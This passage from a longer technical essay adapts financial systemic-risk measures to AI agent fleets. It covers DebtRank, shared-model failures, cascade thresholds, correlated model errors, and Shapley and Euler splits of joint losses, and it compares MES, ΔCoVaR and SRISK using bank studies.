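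The original DebtRank also lets each bank pass on distress only once, as the review *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) explains. This rule stops distress from going round a loop of loans forever, but it can leave out real losses. Suppose a fourth agent depends on C with weight 0.5. When A fails, C first loses 0.3 and passes on 0.15. C then loses another 0.3 through B but can't pass any of it on, so the fourth agent's calculated loss is 0.15 instead of 0.3. In a later paper also titled *DebtRank*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) rederived the method from banks' balance sheets, partly to correct underestimates on networks of certain shapes. The steps above avoid the underestimate in this example because they pass on every rise in distress.

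Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to the institutions that borrowed from the Federal Reserve's $1.2 trillion emergency programme in 2008–2010. The 22 that received most of the money were so closely connected that each became systemically important at the peak of the crisis. Some fairly small banks ranked near the top, which led to the phrase "too central to fail". A small agent could easily become just as central, since all the other agents in a system may depend on one that looks up customer records.

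Outsiders seldom know which banks have lent to which, so studies of banks often have to guess the links. In a correction to their paper, Bardoscia and colleagues report results for 183 European banks as averages over 100 reconstructed networks, and rank the banks separately by impact on others and by vulnerability. A company that runs its own agents has less need to guess, because it can log every message and file that passes between them.

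### Where the scores break down

If A and B fail together, C loses 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the joint score is 0.27. The separate scores for A and B add up to more than that, 0.57, because A's score already includes the damage that passes through B. In a reconstructed network of 19 banks, *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) found that every pair of simultaneous failures did less damage than the sum of the two separate scores. DebtRank scores therefore cannot be used directly as shares of a loss, although one can calculate Shapley values from the same network.

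Backups cause the opposite error, which matters more for emergent harm. Suppose C can work with data from either A or B, but needs at least one of them. Someone who tested one failure at a time would see no harm to C and give both links a weight of zero. DebtRank would then predict no harm from losing both agents, although C would stop working. The overloaded service has the same structure, since no agent caused any harm by itself. DebtRank suits cascades in which each link does damage separately, but it can miss harm that requires a combination of links.

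Agents have no loans or capital from which to calculate the weights, but an operator can measure the weights by experiment. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, put errors into teams of agents built on three open-weight Qwen models and recorded how much each agent's output changed when its input changed. They then multiplied and added these responses along the team's links, much as DebtRank does with its weights, to predict how strongly an error would affect the final answer. The predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression that ignored the links.

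The predicted sizes were less impressive, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression. Weights of this quality could help an operator decide which agent to check first, but they would be a poor basis for deciding how much each party should pay. In a more exploratory test, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and tried to identify it. Allowing for damage inherited from upstream agents raised the success rate from 43% to 77%.

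### Harm through a shared resource

Banks can also hurt one another without any loan between them, if they own the same assets. In *Vulnerable Banks* (2015), Robin Greenwood, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar model banks that respond to a loss by selling assets to bring their ratio of assets to equity back to its usual level. In the model, these fire sales push prices down, so every bank that holds the same assets loses money.

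Suppose bank P has assets of 100, including 90 in a certain bond, and equity of 10. Bank Q has assets of 50, including 40 in the same bond, and equity of 25. Each loses 2 on a bad loan. P usually holds assets worth ten times its equity. Its equity is now 8, so it has to cut its assets from 98 to 80 by selling 18. Q usually holds only twice its equity, so it has to sell just 2. If each unit sold lowers the bond's price by 0.1%, P's sales cost Q 0.72, while Q's sales cost P 0.18.

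Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar give each bank one score for the damage its sales do and another for the damage it suffers from other banks' sales. Because the price falls in proportion to the amount sold, the damage from each bank's sales adds up to the total, so this kind of score is better suited than DebtRank to dividing a loss. *Quantification of systemic risk from overlapping portfolios in the financial system* (2018) applies DebtRank to links through shared holdings, and *Systemic stress test model for shared portfolio networks* ranks banks by their holdings during the European debt crisis.

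Agents that retry failed requests behave similarly. Suppose P sends nine more requests for every one that fails, and Q sends one more. If each has two failures, P sends 18 extra requests and Q sends 2, the same numbers as in the fire sale. P is dangerous because of how it reacts to failures, which a count of its requests when none are failing would not reveal. Harm is less reliably proportional to the extra requests here, though, because they do no harm until the service reaches its limit.

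### When the fault is in the shared model

Suppose 100 agents run on one base model, and each fails on one day in a hundred. Half of each agent's failures are its own, and the other half come from a fault in the model that stops all 100 at once. In 1,000 days, the shared fault occurs on about five. On the remaining days, one agent fails every two days on average, and the most that fail on any single day is probably about four.

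| Arrangement | Agents failing on the worst day in 1,000 | Average over the worst 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, one model | 100 | about 52 |
| One agent removed | 99 | about 51 |
| Shared fault removed | about 4 | about 3 |
| Four models, 25 agents on each, independent faults | about 27 | about 26 |

Removing one agent prevents only one of the 100 failures on the worst day, which is that agent's leave-one-out effect, while fixing the shared fault prevents the worst day altogether. If harm occurs only when more than half of the agents fail, as it might when they vote on an answer, every leave-one-out effect is zero, and the method attributes none of the loss to any agent.

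The measures based on share prices do no better. All 100 agents have the same MES, since they fail together on the system's worst days. Each agent also looks dangerous when we condition on its failure, as ΔCoVaR does, because all the others fail too on half of the days when it fails. The equal ranking is fair, but it gives a supervisor no reason to look at the shared model.

When a fault in a shared model stops many agents on the same day, responsibility lies with the model or with the choice to share it. The model's developer could have removed the fault, and whoever put all the agents on one model could have limited how many it stopped. If a single company runs all 100 agents, that company made the choice. If 100 operators each picked the same popular model, any one of them could have switched, but this would have reduced the worst day only from 100 failures to 99. In that case nobody decided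 that all the agents would share a model, so the harm again emerges from many separate decisions, this time by the operators.

Spreading the agents over four models keeps the average at one failure a day, but there are about 20 days with 25 failures instead of about five days with 100. This is a clear improvement if harm grows faster than the number of failures, for example because staff can cover for 25 agents but not for 100. If each failure does the same harm regardless of how many other agents fail, the total harm is unchanged.

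### Whether a larger fleet dilutes the risk

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph by two authors at the Federal Reserve, analyse the same problem for fleets of any size. In their model, each agent's harm is the sum of a common shock and some harm of its own. The shock has probability p and adds an amount M to the average harm per agent. The agents' own harms are independent of one another and of the shock, with the same average for all. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

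M × p ÷ (share of cases in the tail) + average own harm

The formula applies when the probability of a shock is no greater than the share of cases in the tail, so that the worst cases include every shock. In an example, Nagaraj and Lee set M to 1, p to 3%, average own harm to 0.15 and the tail to the worst 5% of cases. Expected shortfall is then 0.03 ÷ 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with an average harm of 0.18 over all cases. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the common shock, expected shortfall falls towards 0.15 as agents are added, because random variations in their own harm average out.

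The floor follows almost directly from the assumptions, since averaging cannot reduce something that every agent shares. The formula still helps separate the risk that a larger fleet dilutes from the risk that it does not. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers themselves and acknowledge that the probability of the shock is very hard to estimate, because a fleet's history may contain one such event or none.

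They treat cascades in a separate model. What matters there is how many other agents each affected agent goes on to affect. If an agent has ten links on average and a fault crosses each with a probability of 8%, that number, the branching ratio, is 0.8, and the cascade dies out after reaching a handful of agents. Above a ratio of 1, a cascade can take over a fixed fraction S of even a very large fleet, where

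S = 1 − e^(−ratio × S)

At a ratio of 1.2, a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet, and at a ratio of 2 it reaches about 80%. Increasing the probability per link from 8% to 12% raises the ratio from 0.8 to 1.2. Splitting a fleet with a ratio of 2 into four isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to about 20% of the fleet, but an attacker can avoid this limit by starting an outbreak in every group.

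These figures are based on the assumptions that every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked, that a fault crosses each link independently, and that the fleet is very large. Real networks of agents have hubs, such as a coordinator that every other agent consults. Nagaraj and Lee expect other networks to have a threshold too, but not at exactly the same value.

Under this model, the agent where a large outbreak began seems to deserve little blame for its size, because at a ratio of 2, about 80% of possible starting points would have led to an outbreak just as large. The size depended on the number of links and how easily harm crossed them, and the platform's designer usually chooses both. An audit of those links also has to cover messages, because a fleet with a ratio of 0.8 through shared tools and credentials reaches 1.2 if persuasive messages between agents add 0.4, provided that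 a persuaded agent then spreads the harm by both routes.

Agents can also act alike without sharing a model. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents imitate one another more in bad conditions than in good ones, a fleet whose agents all run on different models still has a loss floor above its average. They call the rise in imitation a conjecture, and the evidence they cite is partly reassuring. In experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025), language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for human finance professionals, but nobody had tested whether the models imitate more under stress.

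A hidden common fault, a cascade and mutual imitation all make failures cluster, so an operator cannot tell from fleet-wide totals which one is at work. The operator can distinguish them by experiment, for instance by changing which agents may message one another and checking whether joint failures become rarer. If joint failures do not become rarer, a shared component is the more likely cause.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

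The figure of 27 failures on the worst day with four models depends on the assumption that the models fail independently. The available evidence, which is about wrong answers to test questions, gives little support to that assumption.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the study that found 60% agreement on wrong answers across 350 models, also examined which models err alike. Among 349 open models, sharing a developer and sharing an underlying architecture each raised agreement by about seven percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across developers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. An operator who uses two suppliers may therefore be getting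 nearly the same model from both.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In other fields, voting did worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

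Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often all of them fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. Chen compares this with the formulas that banks used to price bundles of loans, which had a similar difficulty with joint defaults. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. The rate also depends heavily on the type of task. Joint failure was not a problem on multiple-choice science questions, but it affected 12.7% of the same questions when the models had to write out their own answers.

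Lower correlation does not help much if the models themselves are inaccurate. For two models with equal error rates, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, have a formula that reduces to

both wrong = (error rate)² + correlation × error rate × (1 − error rate)

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong together 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In tests on 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose slightly.

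Models' forecasts may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is loose.

Joint errors do not prove that the models share a flaw, since they may all get a hard or ambiguous question wrong. Kohli tried to account for this by grouping questions by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each. This measure of difficulty explained about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or 13.5% with finer groups. The true figure could be higher, because what people find hard may differ from what models find hard. If the rest of the gap comes from overlapping training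 data or similar training methods, part of the responsibility lies upstream of any one model, and switching supplier would not remove the problem. Outages and faulty updates are different, because there is no obvious reason for two developers' servers to fail on the same day.

### Whether errors grow as they pass between agents

Reid and colleagues argue that an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed output without the check a human colleague might make, so one unpredictable mistake can cause a much larger failure. The experiments so far give a more mixed picture. When Yu and colleagues fed false information to a single agent, so that the error had to spread through the team, the accuracy of the team's final answers fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average across six team designs. When they fed the same information to every agent that read the shared input, accuracy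 fell by 16 to 27 points.

The design of the team also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and reported that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator that checked the work. The separate agents did not communicate, so the larger figure reflects mistakes that reached the final result unchecked rather than mistakes that spread between agents. An operator who leaves out the check is responsible for some of that difference, even if the model made the original mistake.

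Passing work along a chain can also remove errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of agents on three models and scored each answer for unsupported claims. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents may have removed some true statements along with the false ones. Each agent received the original question along with the earlier answers, so it could check the answers against the question. GPT-3.5 apparently had no such reference when it lost accuracy by repeatedly rewriting news articles. Whether an early mistake grows or fades may depend on what information later agents receive, which the operator decides in most systems.

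## Splitting a joint loss into shares that add up

Leave-one-out effects and DebtRank scores can both add up to more than the actual loss because they count the same harm more than once. The Shapley value divides the loss into shares that add up to the total. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group gains by cooperating, and the arithmetic is the same for losses.

It starts from a harm function, which gives the harm that each possible group of agents would cause if only that group were running. For the overloaded service, the harm is zero for any single agent and for B and C together, $10,000 for A with either B or C, and $40,000 for all three. We then imagine starting the agents one at a time and charge each for the harm it adds to that of the agents already running. An agent's Shapley value is its average charge over all possible orders:

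share = average over all orders of (harm of the agent and those before it − harm of those before it)

Three agents can start in six orders.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $0 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| A, C, B | $0 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| B, A, C | $10,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| B, C, A | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| C, A, B | $10,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| C, B, A | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
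| Average | $16,667 | $11,667 | $11,667 |

Each row adds up to $40,000, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The orders are hypothetical, so C's share would still be $11,667 even if its requests had actually arrived last and pushed the service over its limit.

### The conditions behind the formula

Averaging over orders may look arbitrary, but it is the only rule that meets four conditions. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, state them for banks. For agents, they amount to the following:

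- The shares add up to the total harm.
- Two agents that add the same harm to every group get the same share, as B and C do.
- An agent that adds no harm to any group gets a share of zero, as D would.
- If one harm function is a weighted sum of two others, each agent's share is the same weighted sum of its shares under those two.

The last condition helps when nobody is sure how much harm occurred. An investigator who thinks each excess request probably cost $1,000 but may have cost $2,000 can calculate the shares for each figure, then average them, weighting each result by the probability of its figure. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis recommend this for combining rival models of a financial crisis.

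Under the formula, each agent in any pair also changes the other's share by the same amount. If B had not been running, A and C would have caused $10,000 of harm and owed $5,000 each, so B's presence raises A's share by $11,667. If A had not been running, B would have owed nothing, so A's presence raises B's share by the same $11,667.

This even split is a convention about fairness, and it ignores fault. If A broke the service's rules and B kept to them, their shares would still be the same unless the harm function reflected the rules. Some writers on tort law have nevertheless proposed using Shapley shares to divide damages.

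### Why large banks get more than a proportional share

For banks, the natural harm function is the expected shortfall of each group. Tarashev and colleagues simulate banks whose assets depend partly on a shared shock and partly on shocks specific to each bank. A bank defaults when its assets fall too far, and its creditors then lose 55% of what it owes them. A group's expected shortfall is its average loss in the worst 0.2% of cases.

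In one simulated system, three large banks make up 40% of the total and 25 small banks make up the rest. Each large bank is about 5.6 times the size of a small one, but its share of the risk is about 18 times as large. Tarashev and colleagues prove more generally that if two banks differ only in size, the ratio of their Shapley values is at least the ratio of their sizes. This is because whenever the smaller bank's failure alongside certain others is bad enough to count among the worst cases, the larger bank's failure alongside the same others is too, but the reverse isn't always true.

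The theorem assumes that a bank adds no more risk to a larger group than to a smaller one. This is usually true of diversified portfolios but not of the overloaded service, where A adds nothing alone, $10,000 when it joins B, and $40,000 when it joins B and C. A sends 1.67 times as many requests as B, but its share of the loss is only 1.43 times B's. A rule that charges the largest members extra may therefore suit banks but not agents that crowd a shared resource.

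Even among real banks, size did not reliably predict an institution's share. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, applied the method to 20 large international institutions, using estimates from the end of 2007. The largest institution had the largest share, but one of the smallest had the fourth-largest because its probability of default was comparatively high.

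A large share does not necessarily show where to intervene, either. Tarashev and colleagues compared ways of setting capital requirements that all reduce the system's risk to the same level. When banks differed only in their exposure to the common shock, equalising Shapley values relative to size required capital worth 3.8% of assets, compared with 4% when every bank had the same requirement. When the banks with high exposure were also small, equalising Shapley values required 4.6%, compared with 4.4% under equal requirements. Bluhm and Krahnen (2011), in *Default Risk in an Interconnected Banking System with Endogeneous Asset Markets*, modelled three banks that lend to one another and hold assets whose prices fall when banks sell. They similarly found that the bank that contributed most to the risk was not necessarily the one where extra capital protected the system best.

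### Taking part in bad events and contributing to them

A supervisor can also fix the set of bad events in advance and measure how much each bank loses in them, as marginal expected shortfall does. Weighted by bank size, the results are also Shapley values, but for a harm function under which a bank adds the same amount to every group it joins, so they leave out any effect banks have on one another. Drehmann and Tarashev (2011), in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, call this measure a bank's participation in systemic events. To measure its contribution, they recompute the worst cases for every group of banks.

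An example from Tarashev and colleagues shows how much participation and contribution can differ. Five small banks each make up 7% of a system and five large ones 13% each. The system's value at risk equals the loss from two large banks failing together, so the large banks account for all of the participation. Yet without the small banks, the value at risk would be half as large, and their combined contribution is 34%. If the correlation between banks is somewhat higher, value at risk equals the loss from four small banks failing, so the small banks account for all of the participation, but their contribution falls only to 28%.

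Loans between banks widen the gap between participation and contribution. When one bank's default brings down a bank that lent to it, participation assigns the resulting loss to the lender, whose own creditors go unpaid. Contribution splits it equally between lender and borrower. Drehmann and Tarashev calculated both measures for 20 large international banks, using balance sheets from the end of 2009. The figures are percentages of what the 20 banks together owe to non-bank creditors.

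| Bank | Role in lending between banks | Participation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Risky mainly as a borrower | 0.20% | 0.27% |
| R | Vulnerable mainly as a lender | 0.19% | 0.13% |

The two banks are almost equal by participation, but E's contribution is about twice R's. Because the loans between the banks were not public, Drehmann and Tarashev constructed a plausible network, and these figures are for one with concentrated links. With links spread as evenly as possible, the differences are in the same direction but smaller.

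They also modelled a clearing house, which only passes money between banks and owes nothing to outsiders. Its participation is zero by construction, but its contribution is positive because it connects banks that would otherwise be separate. An agent that relays work between other agents is in much the same position. If an investigator counts only the harm that appears in each agent's output, the relay will look harmless, while the agent that publishes the final answer will look responsible for errors it received.

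### Marginal effect times size

The Shapley value treats each agent as either running or absent. Euler allocation starts instead from small changes in how much each agent does:

share = marginal effect × amount of activity

Suppose the daily losses of two agents vary independently, with standard deviations of $3,000 and $4,000. The standard deviation of their combined loss is $5,000, because 3² + 4² = 5². Increasing the first agent's activity by 1% raises the combined figure by about $18, and increasing the second's by 1% raises it by about $32. Multiplying by 100 gives shares of $1,800 and $3,200, which add up to $5,000.

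Euler shares add up to the total if the total is smooth, so that the effects of small changes add up, and if it scales in proportion, so that 1% more of everything produces 1% more harm. Expected shortfall meets the second condition and, in most models with continuous losses, the first. A firm's Euler share of expected shortfall is its marginal expected shortfall multiplied by its weight.

The harm from overloading the service is not proportional to the number of requests. If every agent doubled its requests, the harm would rise from $40,000 to $150,000, because capacity would stay at 70. This is why multiplying the marginal effect of $1,000 by each agent's requests gave a total of $110,000. Treating the capacity as a fourth participant with a share of −$70,000 would make the shares add up to $40,000, but somebody would then have to decide which agents get the credit for it.

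Thresholds violate the smoothness condition. At exactly 70 requests, one more costs $1,000 and one fewer saves nothing, so there is no single marginal effect to multiply. Euler allocation fails more badly when harm is irreversible. Suppose the service crashes as soon as the load passes 70, and the crash costs $40,000 however large the excess. At 110 requests, one more or one fewer makes no difference, so every marginal effect is zero and Euler allocation assigns the loss to no one. The same happens when agents delete the only copy of a file, since nothing they do afterwards can increase that loss.

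Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use Euler shares to divide the risk of a single AI system among its training data, its hardware and its model. They infer a risk rating for each component from the system's behaviour, then multiply it by the component's marginal effect on total risk to get that component's share. They prove that the shares add up to the total risk if that total is smooth and scales in proportion to the ratings, but describe proportional scaling as a modelling assumption that AI risk need not satisfy.

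Euler shares probably do not add up to the total when harm is emergent. If bad data is dangerous only in combination with a capable model, total risk might be the product of the two ratings. Doubling both ratings would then quadruple the risk, and the Euler shares would add up to twice the total. The same would be true of two agents that are harmless separately but whose joint harm grows with the product of their activity levels.

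### What "without this agent" means

The Shapley value requires a figure for the harm each group of agents would have caused without the others, though it doesn't require smoothness or proportional scaling. The calculations so far have assumed that an absent agent sends no requests. But without A, its operator might have used an older program that sent 20 requests. B and C would then have caused $10,000 of harm without A, the same as any other pair. Or, if the service had allotted 10 requests to A and 30 each to B and C, an investigator might compare each agent's conduct with its allotment.

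| What replaces an absent agent | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $16,667 | $11,667 | $11,667 |
| An older program sending 20 requests for A, nothing for B or C | $13,333 | $13,333 | $13,333 |
| The same agent keeping to its allotment | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |

The agents did the same things in every row, and all three sets of shares satisfy the four conditions, so the choice between them depends on the purpose. The first row suits a decision about whether to run the agents at all, and the last suits a dispute about who broke the rules. The middle row is the most realistic forecast of what removing A would change, but it depends on what A's operator would have done instead, and the operator has an interest in naming a program that sends many requests.

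The choice also matters for banks. When Drehmann and Tarashev remove a bank, the other banks move what they had lent it into a safe asset and replace what they had borrowed from it with loans from outside the system. An earlier group of researchers instead kept the remaining banks' losses the same as in the full network. In a simulated system of nine banks, where one bank borrows from four and lends to the other four, that bank's share is 2.06% of the system's size by the first method and 1.56% by the second. The clearing house's share drops from 0.22% to zero, because the second method removes the institution but keeps the losses that passed through it.

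### The cost of calculating every group

With n agents there are 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one, so three agents form eight. Drehmann and Tarashev had to trace defaults through just over a million groups for their 20 banks. A retailer's forty agents form about 1.1 trillion groups, and testing them all at one second each would take roughly 35,000 years.

The calculation becomes feasible if one draws a random sample of orders, adds the agents one at a time in each order, and averages what each agent adds to the loss. A thousand random orders of forty agents require 40,000 tests, or about 11 hours at one second each. The estimated shares still add up to the total, because the charges in each sampled order do, but each share has a margin of error. In the three-agent example, A's charge varies between orders with a standard deviation of about $17,000, so the standard error of A's estimated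 share is about $1,700 after 100 random orders and $170 after 10,000.

That precision is probably enough for deciding which agent to examine, but 100 orders may not be enough for setting payments when two agents have similar shares. If many agents are interchangeable, we can also test combinations of types. Forty agents, 20 of each of two types, form only 441 different combinations.

Testing a group takes a single subtraction for the overloaded service, but for agents that react to one another it means running the group again in simulation, as researchers have done with agents built on language models. Such agents may behave differently each time, so each group may need several runs.

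### When one agent becomes several

Suppose A's operator replaces A with two agents that send 25 requests each. The total load, the total harm and the behavior of B and C stay the same. No pair of the four agents now exceeds the limit. The two new agents together with either B or C cause $10,000 of harm, and either new agent together with both B and C causes $15,000. Averaging over the 24 possible orders gives $9,167 to each new agent and $10,833 each to B and C. A's operator therefore owes $18,333 instead of $16,667.

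In this case splitting costs the operator money. If B and C merged into one agent that sends 60 requests, that agent would owe $20,000, instead of the $23,333 that B and C owe together. When the harm is a crash with a fixed cost, splitting saves A's operator money. The whole $40,000 then falls on whichever agent takes the load past 70, and a single large agent does so in four of the six orders.

| How A's operator sends its 50 requests | Its share at $1,000 per excess request | Its share of a $40,000 crash |
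|---|---|---|
| One agent | $16,667 | $26,667 |
| Two agents, 25 each | $18,333 | $20,000 |
| Five agents, 10 each | $18,571 | $15,238 |

An operator who expects crashes can therefore cut its bill by more than 40% by splitting the same requests among five copies. Adding idle copies doesn't change the bill, because an agent that adds no harm gets no share.

Banks have less opportunity to do this, and splitting a bank can change the risk itself. In simulations by Tarashev and colleagues, spreading the small banks' 60% of the system over 25 banks instead of five reduces their combined share of the risk from 57% to 32%. But the system's expected shortfall also falls by about 6%, because the smaller banks do not all fail together. Copies of an agent that share every fault do not reduce the total risk in this way, so any reduction in their operator's share is added to the shares of others.

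One remedy is to group agents under their operators before dividing the harm. An operator could still try to spread its agents over several companies, which may well be worth the effort if the liability is large enough.

Another remedy is to base shares on what agents do rather than on how many agents there are. Aumann–Shapley allocation, which is related to both methods, increases everyone's activity together from zero to its actual level and averages the marginal effect along the way. For the overloaded service, the marginal effect is zero until the load reaches 70 and $1,000 per request from there to 110, an average of about $364. Multiplying this average by each agent's requests gives the same shares as dividing the loss by load. Splitting A does not change the share of the loss assigned to its 50 requests, because each request counts the same whoever sends it.

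*Scalar systemic risk measures and Aumann-Shapley allocations* (Overbeck and Schindler, 2021) applies a rule of this kind to financial systems and shows that the shares add up when the risk measure is smooth. The loss from a crash with a fixed cost is not smooth, because it jumps when the crash occurs. The marginal effect is zero on both sides of the jump, so the average is zero and the rule leaves the whole $40,000 unassigned. One could still divide the loss in proportion to requests, but marginal effects would not support that choice.

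## Where the financial measures disagree and how uncertain they are

Two people who accept the same harm function will calculate the same Shapley shares. Marginal expected shortfall (MES), ΔCoVaR and SRISK are more open to dispute, because supervisors have to estimate them from limited share-price data and the measures often pick out different banks. In some plausible cases, a bank's score falls when the bank becomes more dangerous.

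### Three lists of ten firms

Benoit and colleagues ranked 94 American financial firms by each of the three measures on 2,767 trading days from 2000 to 2010 and compared the top tens. On 1,263 of those days (45.7%), no firm was in all three top tens.

| Measures | Average overlap of the top tens | Firms in common on 31 December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| MES and ΔCoVaR | 43% | 3 |
| MES and SRISK | 18.9% | 2 |
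| SRISK and ΔCoVaR | 9.9% | 0 |

Two lists of ten firms picked at random from 94 would overlap by 10.6% on average, so SRISK and ΔCoVaR agreed no more often than chance would predict. Longer lists did not agree much more. On the last day of the sample, only three firms were in the top 20 of all three measures.

The overlap between MES and SRISK ranged from zero to 60%. It peaked in October 2008, when the crisis was at its height and already obvious. Share prices were moving together then, which raised both measures for many of the same firms.

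Each measure ranked firms in nearly the same order from one day to the next, so erratic rankings do not explain why the measures disagreed. Benoit and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each day's order and the next day's, where 1 means the same order. It averaged 0.913 for MES, 0.934 for ΔCoVaR and 0.977 for SRISK. A correlation of 0.913 means that about 96% of pairs of firms kept their order.

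### What each ranking follows

On an average day, the ten firms with the highest MES included eight or nine of the ten with the highest betas, as one would expect from the formula.

SRISK mostly ranks firms by debt. Until early 2007 its top ten matched the ten firms with the highest leverage, and after the 2008 crisis it almost always matched the ten with the largest liabilities. From 2008 to 2010, liabilities explained 83% of the differences in SRISK between firms, while beta explained about 12%.

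ΔCoVaR is harder to summarise. It follows a firm's own VaR over time, but on the last day of the sample only three firms were in the top ten for both measures. VaR explained 25% of the differences in ΔCoVaR between firms, and beta explained 33%. Together with market value, liabilities and leverage, they explained only 44%.

The simple model from which Benoit and colleagues derived the measures helps explain the pattern. If returns follow a bell curve, ΔCoVaR ranks firms by their correlation with the market, while MES ranks them by correlation multiplied by volatility. Suppose firm G has a correlation of 0.7 and a daily volatility of 1.5%, and firm H has 0.5 and 3%. G has the higher ΔCoVaR, but H has the higher MES because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1.5. If G and H have little debt, SRISK is zero for both, and a heavily indebted firm with a low beta may rank above them.

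The inputs to these measures change slowly. Firms report their liabilities once a quarter, and today's estimate of a beta or a VaR uses almost the same data as yesterday's. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the ranking is right. Benoit and colleagues did not try to establish which measure was correct, because nobody can observe, even afterwards, how much a given firm contributed to the system's risk. Operators who can rerun their AI agents with one removed are better placed to measure each agent's contribution, at least for harm that a simulation can reproduce.

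### Proving that a bank is among the riskiest

Suppose that one of the measures is exactly the right one. A supervisor would still have only a few years of data from which to estimate it. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015), in *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk*, tested how much this matters for the 200 largest American financial firms in each year, on the assumption that the 20 with the highest true scores are dangerous. Their test works as follows:

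1. Take five years of daily returns.
2. Make 1,000 artificial histories by drawing blocks of about 40 days at random from the real one.
3. Calculate every firm's score in each history and rank the firms.
4. Count a firm as proven risky if it is in the top 20 in at least 90% of the histories.

A measure's reliability is the share of the 20 risky firms that a supervisor could prove risky with it. Over 1974–2012, reliability averaged 39% (about eight firms) for MES and 6% (about one firm) for ΔCoVaR. The highest-scoring firm could usually be proven risky, but the evidence was much weaker for firms further down the list.

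These figures overstate how well the measures perform, because Danielsson and colleagues assume that each measure would rank the firms perfectly with unlimited data and never flags a safe firm as risky. The gap between the two measures is probably partly due to how they were set up. MES uses the market's worst 5% of days, about 63 in five years, while Danielsson and colleagues calculated ΔCoVaR at the 1% level, which leaves only about 13 days.

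Both measures are more reliable when "risky" is defined more broadly. Reliability rises to 54% for MES and 21% for ΔCoVaR if the riskiest quarter of firms count as risky, and falls to 27% for MES and about 1.5% for ΔCoVaR if only the riskiest 5% do.

### Stricter rules for some banks or for all

Whether 39% is good enough depends on the alternative. Danielsson and colleagues compare a targeted policy, under which only the banks proven risky must hold more capital, with a blanket policy, under which every bank must. They need three numbers:

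- the crisis cost, which is the expected yearly cost of crises if no risky bank holds extra capital
- the capital cost, which is the yearly cost to the economy if all banks hold it
- the share of banks that are risky.

Extra capital removes the danger from a risky bank, so the blanket policy costs only the capital cost. Under the targeted policy, the risky banks that the supervisor misses can still cause a crisis, and the banks it catches must hold capital:

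cost of targeting = (1 − reliability) × crisis cost + reliability × risky share × capital cost

Setting this equal to the capital cost and solving for reliability gives the lowest reliability at which targeting is worthwhile:

threshold = (crisis cost − capital cost) ÷ (crisis cost − risky share × capital cost)

Danielsson and colleagues take their main figures from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks. With a crisis cost of 2.64% of national output, a capital cost of 0.72% and one risky bank in ten, the threshold is 1.92 ÷ 2.568, or 75%, which neither measure reached in any year.

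| Capital cost (share of output) | Crises have no lasting effect (0.80%) | Moderate lasting effect (2.64%) | Large lasting effect (6.62%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | 58% | 88% | 95% |
| 0.72% | 11% | 75% | 90% |
| 1.08% | 0% | 62% | 85% |

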